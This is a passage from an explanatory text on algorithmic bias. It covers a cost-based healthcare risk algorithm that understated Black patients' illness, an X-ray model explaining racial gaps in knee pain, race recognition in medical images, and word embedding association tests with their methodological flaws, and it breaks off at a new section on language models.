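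The researchers compared these scores with how ill the patients were. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't show how severe they are, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse anaemia, worse kidney function and less well-controlled diabetes. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

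### Why accurate predictions understated illness

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its developers had left out race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A check that only compared the costs of Black and white patients with the same score would have found little wrong.

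But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To see how this affects the scores, suppose that a health system spends $2,500 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $2,000 on each condition of a Black patient.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
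| Black | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Black | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

A programme that admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000 would accept the white patient with four conditions, but a Black patient would need five. Black patients at the cutoff are therefore sicker than white patients with the same score, even though every cost prediction is correct.

A model given only the number of conditions would have predicted the same cost for the two patients with four conditions. The real algorithm also used the previous year's bills and procedures. Someone who received less care one year will probably receive less the next, so the algorithm predicts a lower cost for them, even without information about race. Making it better at predicting cost would not help because, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, when spending is unequal at the same level of health, an accurate prediction of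 cost must be a biased prediction of health.

### What researchers already knew about spending

Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or find child care. Black patients also tend to trust the health system less, which some research traces to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

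The spending pattern fits these explanations. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them received care late.

An analyst can find the spending gap without a model by comparing bills with diagnoses, but it is easy to miss in averages. Black patients at this hospital cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Their average risk score was also slightly higher, so someone who looked only at averages might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

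The audit provided new evidence that a familiar inequality in spending was determining who got extra care, through an algorithm whose developers had deliberately excluded race. Outsiders can rarely show this because companies keep their algorithms private. The researchers had the inputs, the scores and the target, roughly the access that Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to give investigators.

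The audit is much weaker evidence about anyone's attitudes. A patient's bill may be low because a doctor offered less care, because the patient did not come back, or because the patient could not get to the clinic, and the algorithm's output doesn't show which.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how many Black patients the programme was missing. They first ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

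No working algorithm could make these swaps, because they depend on how ill patients turned out to be in the year the algorithm was predicting. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

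| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, but those selected accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that wants to find expensive patients. The models differed much less in accuracy than in the patients they selected. A developer comparing them on accuracy alone might have considered the choice of target a technical detail.

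Doctors made the final decision for most patients and could have used what they knew to correct the scores, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors had the patients' medical records, so better information alone may not be enough to undo a misleading score.

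### Objections to the audit

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that a hospital can reasonably run the programme partly to save money, and they note that the whole industry uses cost as the target for prediction. But they cite evidence that these programmes don't reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost, which would also have selected more Black patients.

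The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health, because a condition appears in the records only after someone has diagnosed it. The Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients. This probably makes the audit's estimate too small, because patients with undiagnosed conditions look healthier than they are.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) raises another limitation, which is that the evidence comes from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

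The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. In a test on the manufacturer's data, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build an improved version into a later release, but the test doesn't show what hospitals went on to use. The 2026 article calls the corrected algorithm much fairer and more accurate, but cites only the original paper for this.

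In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called AEquity to catch such problems in health care datasets before anyone trains a model on them. It uses learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as it receives more examples.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Spending was a poor proxy because patients received unequal care. A medical measurement can also be a poor proxy, even though it looks more objective. Osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, affects the knees of about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Radiologists usually grade its severity from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade.

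This mismatch led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The grade might also be missing damage inside the knee. These explanations call for different treatment, because surgery and physical therapy act on the knee, while psychological and social support is meant to help with stress.

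A study by Pierson and colleagues (2021) used a model to choose between these explanations. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles it out because the researchers developed their algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity. Most earlier X-ray models were trained to reproduce radiologists' grades, so they would miss anything the grades left out. Pierson and colleagues instead trained theirs to predict how much pain patients reported.

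Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people, each recording one knee at one visit. Participants answered questions about pain during everyday movements, which produced a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (none). The model's only input was the X-ray image. The researchers trained it on 2,877 people and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black. During training, the model also had to predict the radiologist's grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

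In the test group, Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. Adjusting for the model's prediction instead reduced it to 6.1 points. The share of the gap that the model explained was therefore about

(10.6 − 6.1) / 10.6 = 42%

or 43% before rounding. The model also explained more than the grade did of the gaps by income and education.

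| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the radiologist's grade | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black patients | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

More than half of the racial gap remained. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends training models on outcomes or on patients' own reports, but it overstates the result when it says the model eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment. The model also predicted individual people's pain poorly, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. A finding about groups can still be useful, because individual differences unrelated to race largely average out.

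### A scale developed on a narrow population

Kellgren and Lawrence developed their scale decades ago in white British populations, so it may describe the kinds of damage common among those patients and miss other kinds. Pierson and colleagues could test whether the mix of patients mattered for their own model.

The researchers trained one version of the model with no Black patients and five versions on mixed groups of the same size. The mixed versions explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologist's grade did, compared with 2.3 times for the version trained without Black patients. The mix of patients clearly mattered, but even that version did better than the grade, so the narrow population behind the grading scale can't be the only reason the grade missed so much of the gap. Part of the improvement probably came from using pain as the target, or from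 letting the model use features that the scale's designers had not chosen.

The scale could miss pain simply because it has only five levels. To check this, the researchers sorted the model's predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. The predictions still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did.

These differences could affect who gets surgery. Patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement, though formal guidelines don't require a high grade. Black patients in the study had lower odds of having had knee surgery and about twice the odds of taking opioids. The researchers simulated a rule under which people are considered for surgery if they have both severe pain and a severe X-ray. Using the model's prediction in place of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The simulation kept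 the total number of X-rays classed as severe the same, so some other knees were no longer classed as severe. It did not test whether the people who newly qualified would benefit from surgery.

### Whether the pain is in the knee

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published slides about the study. According to the slides, if a model can predict pain from an image of the knee, the pain comes from the knee and not from the patient's mind or ability to cope.

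An X-ray may contain clues about a person's weight, age or hospital, and a model can use any of them to predict pain without detecting its cause. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated it with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which Pierson and colleagues had also used. According to Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where Schilling works, they trained models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science gives the accuracy as 73% for beer and 63% for beans. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the problem goes beyond clues about race or gender, and that a model could learn the year an X-ray was taken.

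A model could predict beer drinking from knee X-rays by picking up signs of age, sex and place, since beer drinking may well vary with all three. The pain model might be doing something similar.

Pierson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They adjusted for each patient's age, sex, weight relative to height, smoking, drinking, history of knee injury and recruitment site, and the model's prediction was still strongly related to pain. They also trained the model on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for every site. On average, it explained 31% of the racial gap at the site left out of training, compared with 7% for the grade. A model that relied only on features specific to particular sites should have failed this test. The 31% is lower than the model's original result, which suggests that some of its original success depended on where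 the X-rays came from, although the smaller training sets may also have contributed to the drop.

Patients for whom the model predicted worse pain were also more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even after the researchers accounted for their original pain, and the grades radiologists gave their X-rays tended to worsen more. One would expect both results if the model had detected early damage.

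A separate team at Dartmouth also found that X-rays contain some information about pain. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) trained models on about 53,000 images of single knees, and the models explained 14% of the variation in pain. This supports the earlier result, but both studies used images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so any shortcuts in those images could have affected both.

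Hill and colleagues emphasise that one of their models identified 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. The significance of that figure depends on how many painless knees the model also flagged. With a slightly different definition of pain, their model flagged 62% of painful knees and 39% of the others. For severe pain, it was 96% accurate but found only 4 of 472 cases. Severe pain was rare, so predicting "no severe pain" for almost everyone was nearly always correct.

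Even if the model detects real damage, its results don't show why Black patients have more of it. Heavier work, untreated injuries and later access to care could all contribute. Some or all of the remaining 57% of the gap could also come from the knee rather than from stress or other causes outside it, since one X-ray can't show everything wrong with a joint.

### Models that recognise race in a scan

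If the pain study's model could tell from an X-ray that a patient was Black, it could predict more pain for that reason alone. This shortcut would be a particular problem for the study. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can recognise race from scans, which radiologists generally assume nobody can do.

The researchers trained models to predict the race that patients had reported. On the accuracy measure used in the mug-shot study, where guessing gives 0.5, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays when tested on data from outside their training set. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers then looked for an obvious explanation. A model that used only body-mass index scored 0.55. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65, far below the scores on chest X-rays.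 Removing bone-density information made little difference, and one ninth of an image was usually enough. The models could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that a person could not make out any anatomy.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category, not a biological one, and they could not say what the models were detecting. They worry that a model trained for another purpose could use the same information without anyone noticing. Deleting race from the records would not prevent this, and a radiologist could not detect it by looking at the images. Earlier research had found that chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly classify Black patients and women as healthy. Dargan (2023), in *DL Models Show Bias in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis*, reported differences by sex, and smaller ones by race, in models that diagnose knee osteoarthritis. Neither finding shows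 that the models recognised race, because a model can perform worse for one group for other reasons.

Models do not recognise race equally well in every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well at different hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well from one hospital to another. The researchers concluded that the models were probably relying on known differences between the patient groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

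Checking whether a model contains such information is difficult. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) combines 13 methods of looking for sex, age and race in the internal representations of chest X-ray models. Its developers rely on agreement between the methods because no single one is reliable. When they tested the methods on data that contained no shortcut, three of the 13 reported one every time.

For the knee study, the question is how much of the 43% could come from recognising race. Adjusting for the model's prediction splits the racial gap in pain into two parts:

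10.6 = 4.5 + 6.1

The 4.5 points that the model explains depend on how much more pain it predicts for Black patients on average. If the model recognised race and predicted more pain for every Black patient, the 4.5 would grow and the remaining 6.1 would shrink, even though the model had detected nothing more in the knee.

Pierson and colleagues checked for this and found that the predictions were still related to pain among patients of the same race, income and education. The model had therefore learned more than who belonged to which group. But it could have learned that too, in which case some of the 4.5 points would still come from recognising race.

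The version trained without Black patients is better evidence. It had no examples from which to learn that Black patients report more pain, yet it explained more than twice as much of the gap as the radiologist's grade did. The part of the gap it explained is hard to attribute to recognising race, though it could reflect other differences between the groups that show up in an X-ray, such as body weight.

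Pierson and colleagues could not establish what the model was detecting in the knee. Known X-ray features accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* that models can use ordinary X-rays to infer cartilage and meniscus damage that doctors normally identify with an MRI scan. The pain model might have detected the same damage. However, Pierson and colleagues found that among patients who had MRI scans, radiologists' scores for cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow explained only 2% of the racial gap in pain, while the model explained 52%. Either the MRI scores were too crude to capture the relevant damage, or the model was using something else.

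## Word associations in web text and a century of print

The models described so far learned from records about individual people, such as court files and X-rays. Researchers can also train a model on ordinary text and study the associations it picks up. The simplest model of this kind is a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers, usually about 300. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists.

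A common way to produce the numbers that represent each word is to train a program to fill in blanks. In an example from *Speciesism in everyday language*, the program has to predict the missing word, "knife", in "please put the ____ on the table". After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more likely. "Fork" fits many of the same blanks, so its numbers end up close to those for "knife".

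Two words can be close in a word embedding even if they rarely appear together. For example, Toronto and Melbourne are close because people write about both in the way they write about cities (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019, *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*).

### Measuring an association

A list of 300 numbers works like an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. Researchers usually compare two words by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

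cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (‖w‖ × ‖a‖)

Here w · a means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of the arrow for w. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan built a test on this measure for *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, imitates the Implicit Association Test (IAT) but uses cosine similarity in place of sorting speed. It compares two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, by how close they are to two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. ("Target" here has nothing to do with the quantity a model is trained to predict.) Each target word gets a score:

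score = mean similarity to pleasant words − mean similarity to unpleasant words

The effect size then compares the two sets of target words:

effect size = (mean score of flowers − mean score of insects) / standard deviation of all the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores of all the target words spread around their average. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Word | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | Score |
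|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| tulip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| bee | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.20 and the insects average 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.14, so the effect size is 0.20 / 0.14, or 1.4. The largest possible value is 2. The effect size compares the two groups with each other, so it can be large even when, as here, the insects are on average no closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones.

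To check whether chance could have produced the result, the test divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often another division gives a larger difference.

### Reproducing known biases

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded GloVe, a widely used embedding that its developers had trained on about 840 billion words of web text, and took their word lists from published psychology studies. The embedding reproduced all eight IAT findings they tested.

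| Association | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in web text (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| White-sounding names pleasant, Black-sounding names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men's names with career, women's with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with men, arts with women | 0.82 | 1.06 |
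| Science with men, arts with women | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns are not on the same scale, so the 1.81 for career and family doesn't show that web text is more biased than people. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft, explains why. An IAT involves many people, whose results vary. An embedding averages over everyone who wrote the text, so the only variation left is between words. The table does show that all eight associations point the same way in web text as in people. The draft also reports that the tests gave significant results with a second embedding, trained on Google News.

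The team then tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. The white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words than the Black-sounding names were, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues take this as evidence that implicit bias contributed to the gap in callbacks. The evidence is weak because an embedding, like the triage model, can't show whether it reflects implicit bias or open prejudice.

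Caliskan and colleagues suggest that if a program can acquire these associations from text alone, people might acquire prejudices simply by learning to speak and read. They think researchers should rule out this explanation before turning to more complicated ones. The results don't establish it, since what people already think could also shape what they write.

Associations for occupations and names can be compared with population data. The researchers scored 50 occupations by how much closer each one was to female words, such as "she" and "sister", than to male words. These scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in 2015 US employment statistics. For names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the scores correlated at 0.84 with women's share of people with each name in the 1990 census.

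These results show that an embedding can capture facts about the world from the way people write. This makes it harder to use embeddings to study prejudice, because "nurse" would be close to "she" whether writers thought women were naturally suited to nursing or were only describing the nurses they had met.

Psychologists had already measured all eight associations in people, so reproducing them was a way to test the method. Caliskan and colleagues suggested that if the method held up, it might be used to study people whom nobody can test, such as those who lived in the past.

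### A reading for every decade

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) tried this with American English. They used nine embeddings, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990, that other researchers had trained on text from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English.

Their measure differs slightly from the WEAT. They first averaged the numbers for all the words that represent a group, such as "she" and "female" for women. Then they calculated the distance from this average to each occupation or adjective, and subtracted one group's distance from the other's. They report that its results agree closely with those of other measures. For ethnic groups they used surnames, including 20 Asian ones, mostly Chinese. They couldn't study Black Americans this way because Black and white Americans share too many surnames.

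Before using the embeddings to study the past, Garg and colleagues compared them with census records and old surveys. The table gives r², the share of variation explained, for each comparison. Three use a present-day embedding trained on Google News.

| What the embedding was compared with | r² |
|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 (Google News) | 0.50 |
| Women's share of occupations, each decade from 1910 to 1990 | at least 0.12 |
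| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 (Google News) | 0.28 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 (Google News) | 0.07 |
| How people rated 230 adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.10 |
| Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933, 1951 and 1969 | 0.15 |
| Change in those stereotypes from 1933 to 1969 | 0.47 |

Most of these relationships are weak, though all are statistically significant. The 0.47 figure is the most encouraging for a study of change, but it is based on at most 15 adjectives and the opinions of students at one university.

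For a historical series, it matters more that a score means the same thing in every decade. If the same score meant that women made up 20% of an occupation's workers in 1920 but 40% in 1980, comparing the two decades would be misleading. Garg and colleagues found that a single equation linking scores to women's share of occupations worked nearly as well for all the decades together (r² of 0.24) as one they adjusted for each decade (0.30). In every decade, however, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words.

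The researchers also tried to separate stereotypes from facts. They asked people recruited online to rate how stereotypically male or female various occupations were. For each occupation, they calculated how far the rating and the embedding score each departed from what the actual share of women would predict. The two departures had a correlation of 0.81. When people considered an occupation more feminine than the statistics warranted, its embedding score was usually more feminine than predicted too. This is some of the best evidence that embeddings contain stereotypes as well as employment statistics, though it comes from recent text and recent raters.

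The decade-by-decade series was new. The Princeton surveys cover only three points over 36 years, and nobody can now survey the Americans of 1910. The embeddings provide an estimate for every decade, including the two before the first Princeton survey. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check most of these estimates directly, because they made them to fill in for surveys that don't exist.

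### Women and Asian Americans in print

The researchers looked for turning points by scoring several hundred adjectives in each decade by how strongly each was associated with women rather than men, then correlating the scores between every pair of decades. Scores from neighbouring decades were usually similar. The largest change came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.

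Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women from 1960 onwards. At that rate, they would have been equally associated with both sexes a little after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no detectable change. The adjectives most associated with women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990.

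"Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and was outside the top hundred in 1990. But Garg and colleagues warn against reading too much into single words. In the Google News embedding, "hysterical" is still more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is.

The change for Asian Americans was more dramatic. In 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990, these had given way to words such as "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", which are closer to present-day stereotypes. The associations shifted significantly twice, between the 1950s and 1960s and between the 1970s and 1980s. Garg and colleagues connect the first shift with the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration, and the second with the growing number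 of Asian Americans born in the United States.

These explanations are plausible but untested. Some of the books from the 1960s came out before the law changed, and it is easy to find an event near a break once the break has appeared. As a rough comparison, the researchers note that associations with Russian surnames shift abruptly in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, while those with Hispanic surnames change gradually, as one might expect when no single event dominated the history of Hispanic immigration.

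### Which words go on the list

A researcher's choice of words can reverse the result of a WEAT. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was the maximum of 2 both times, although the underlying differences in similarity were tiny.

With one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, because it is the difference between the two scores divided by their standard deviation, which is always half that difference. The significance test is also uninformative, because two words can be divided between the sets in only two ways.

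The WEATs in the 2017 study used 6 to 32 words in each set, and the lists came from earlier psychology studies, so Caliskan and colleagues couldn't have picked words to suit their conclusion. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the comparison of white-sounding and Black-sounding names with much longer lists of positive and negative words and got the same result. Those lists showed no clear difference between men's and women's names, so long lists don't always produce a bias. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), a study of Japanese text, draws random samples from its word lists for home, work and politics and recalculates the scores for each year. A trend that depended on a few words would vary widely from sample to sample.

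Resampling can't reveal biases on topics that nobody listed, but *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes an automatic search for them.

### How common the words are

The second problem that Ethayarajh and colleagues found is less obvious. In the kinds of embedding they studied, the length of a word's arrow depends on how common the word is, and the formula for cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose the training text links "door" equally to "man" and "woman", so that w · a is 2 for both, and the arrow for "door" has a length of 2. If the arrows for "man" and "woman" have lengths of 4 and 5, the similarities are

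2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.20

and "door" looks slightly male. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" tend to be about equally common, so this error is probably small for gender. There is no such assurance for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They prove that it can indicate bias where the text has none. The practical effect is less clear, because an error that shifts the scores for flowers and insects equally cancels out when the test subtracts one average from the other.

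They also measured whether an embedding exaggerates the associations in its training text. For this they used a different measure, which does not divide by the lengths of the individual gender words:

association = w · (man − woman) / ‖man − woman‖

They averaged the measure over ten word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". Its advantage is that one can also use word counts in the training text to calculate what its value would be if the embedding reproduced the text perfectly.

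In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text. But for 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "architect", the average gender association rose from 0.25 in the text to 0.45 in the embedding. The association of "nurse" with female words rose from 0.19 to 1.05. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to shared neighbouring words. "Nurse" and "she" appear near many of the same words, which pulls them closer together in the embedding than their direct pairings would justify.

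Caliskan and colleagues regard the same process as an advantage because embeddings strengthen the signal, whereas simple counts of which words appear together had given much weaker results in earlier work. Both teams can be right, since an embedding may detect an association well but measure its strength in the text poorly. The exaggeration matters less for comparing decades if it stays about the same, and the steady relationship with census figures suggests that for occupations it roughly did.

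### Name frequency and regional attitudes

If embeddings measure attitudes, places with more biased text should have more biased people. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues tested this in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), using 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding on tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 local tweets. They ran a WEAT on each copy with the same names and the same pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan and colleagues.

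The researchers compared the scores with several measures of racial attitudes and segregation. In the table, 1 means a perfect positive association and 0 means no association. The standard adjustments cover poverty, education, population, density, the rural share of households and region.

| Measure for the metropolitan area | No adjustment | Standard adjustments | Adjusting for how common Black names are |
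|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the race IAT | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Warmer stated feelings towards white people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment among white residents | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White residents' opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Every figure in the first two columns is statistically significant. A researcher who looked only at IAT scores would have had a publishable result that passed the usual checks. The negative figures are a reason for caution, because they mean that places with more racial resentment had less anti-Black text.

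The last column adjusts only for the share of Black-sounding names among all the test names in an area's tweets, and none of its figures is significant. Van Loon and colleagues' explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put rare words near other rare words. A rare name therefore tends to end up near negative words, whatever people write about those who have it. Black-sounding names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so WEAT scores show more anti-Black bias there.

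The adjustment may remove too much, as it can with police stops. If having few Black neighbours makes people more biased, adjusting for name frequency removes part of a real effect. But even then, a researcher could count the names instead, and the WEAT would add nothing reliable. The figure for segregation is a partial exception. It is as large as it was with the standard adjustments and is non-significant only because the uncertainty is greater.

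This finding casts doubt on some earlier results. Caliskan and colleagues had dropped the rarest Black-sounding names from their test because GloVe had too little data on them, but the remaining names may still have been rarer than the white-sounding ones. Van Loon and colleagues also mention Garg and colleagues' work as the kind of research that name frequency might distort. Asian surnames probably became more common in American books as the Asian population grew, and this alone could have moved them away from words like "barbaric" and "monstrous", so the evidence for that shift is weaker than it looked in 2018. Name frequency would not easily explain why "passive" and "inhibited" took their place, or why the changes matched those in the Princeton surveys.

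Van Loon and colleagues recommend adjusting for how common the names are, or using embeddings designed to ignore word frequency.

### What people write and what they believe

Even a perfect measure of text would not measure people's beliefs. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that what people printed in 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes at the time. They also found that in *The New York Times*, words for Islam became more closely associated with words for terrorism after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. Readers' or journalists' attitudes may have changed, but a newspaper that reported the attacks accurately would also have used those words together more often.

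Anthony Greenwald, one of the creators of the IAT, raised a related objection. In *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) argue that the WEAT mixes the views people express openly with associations they don't report. They tried to separate the two by sorting sentences. If a sentence contained a group's name and a pleasant or unpleasant word, they counted its tone as explicit bias. If it instead contained an example of the group, such as a typical first name, they counted its tone as implicit bias. On English Wikipedia, explicit bias favoured African Americans and implicit bias favoured European Americans. The two also pointed in opposite directions on English-language Twitter.

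The result shows that an overall score can hide two opposing patterns. The second pattern may not be implicit bias. People who write about someone called Jamal choose their words as deliberately as people who write about African Americans, and a sentence may be negative because it describes a negative event.

*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes better evidence for a link with implicit associations. Kurdi and colleagues compared 20 social groups, such as Muslims, Christians and unemployed people, in 600 billion words of online text. The groups closer to words for warmth were also closer to words for competence. IAT-type measures showed the same pattern, which contradicts a well-known theory that people tend to see a group as either warm or competent but not both. Because the result was unexpected, the agreement between the text and the IAT-type measures is more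 persuasive here than it is for flowers and insects.

Comparisons between countries give mixed results. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compares Twitter embeddings from 99 countries with official statistics and finds that some gender biases in language correlate with gaps between men and women in status and opportunity. But *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, a study of about 80 languages, finds that the associations of men with careers and science are stronger in text from richer countries. Those scores would therefore probably be a poor way to rank countries by how badly they treat women.

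### Recent work on the test itself

Researchers still use the WEAT and its variants, on material that includes clinical notes and biomedical research. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) argues that the reliability of cosine similarity is therefore a concern for many fields. Anisotropy means that the word vectors in an embedding cluster in some directions instead of spreading out evenly, which can make unrelated words look similar. The paper proposes whitening, which transforms the vectors before the test so that they vary equally in every direction. This addresses the geometry of the embedding, but it doesn't show whether the writers believed what they wrote.

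The WEAT also requires each word to have one fixed list of numbers. In newer language models, a word's numbers change with the sentence around it. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes an adaptation that inserts the test words into template sentences, so researchers have to choose the sentences as well as the words.

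## Language models' judgments of dialects and names

Unlike word embeddings, the language models behind chatbots can answer questions, so researchers can test them much as they test people. Direct questions about a social group reveal little because post-training discourages offensive answers. Researchers have therefore turned to indirect questions, some of which never mention the group they are about.

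### One message in two dialects

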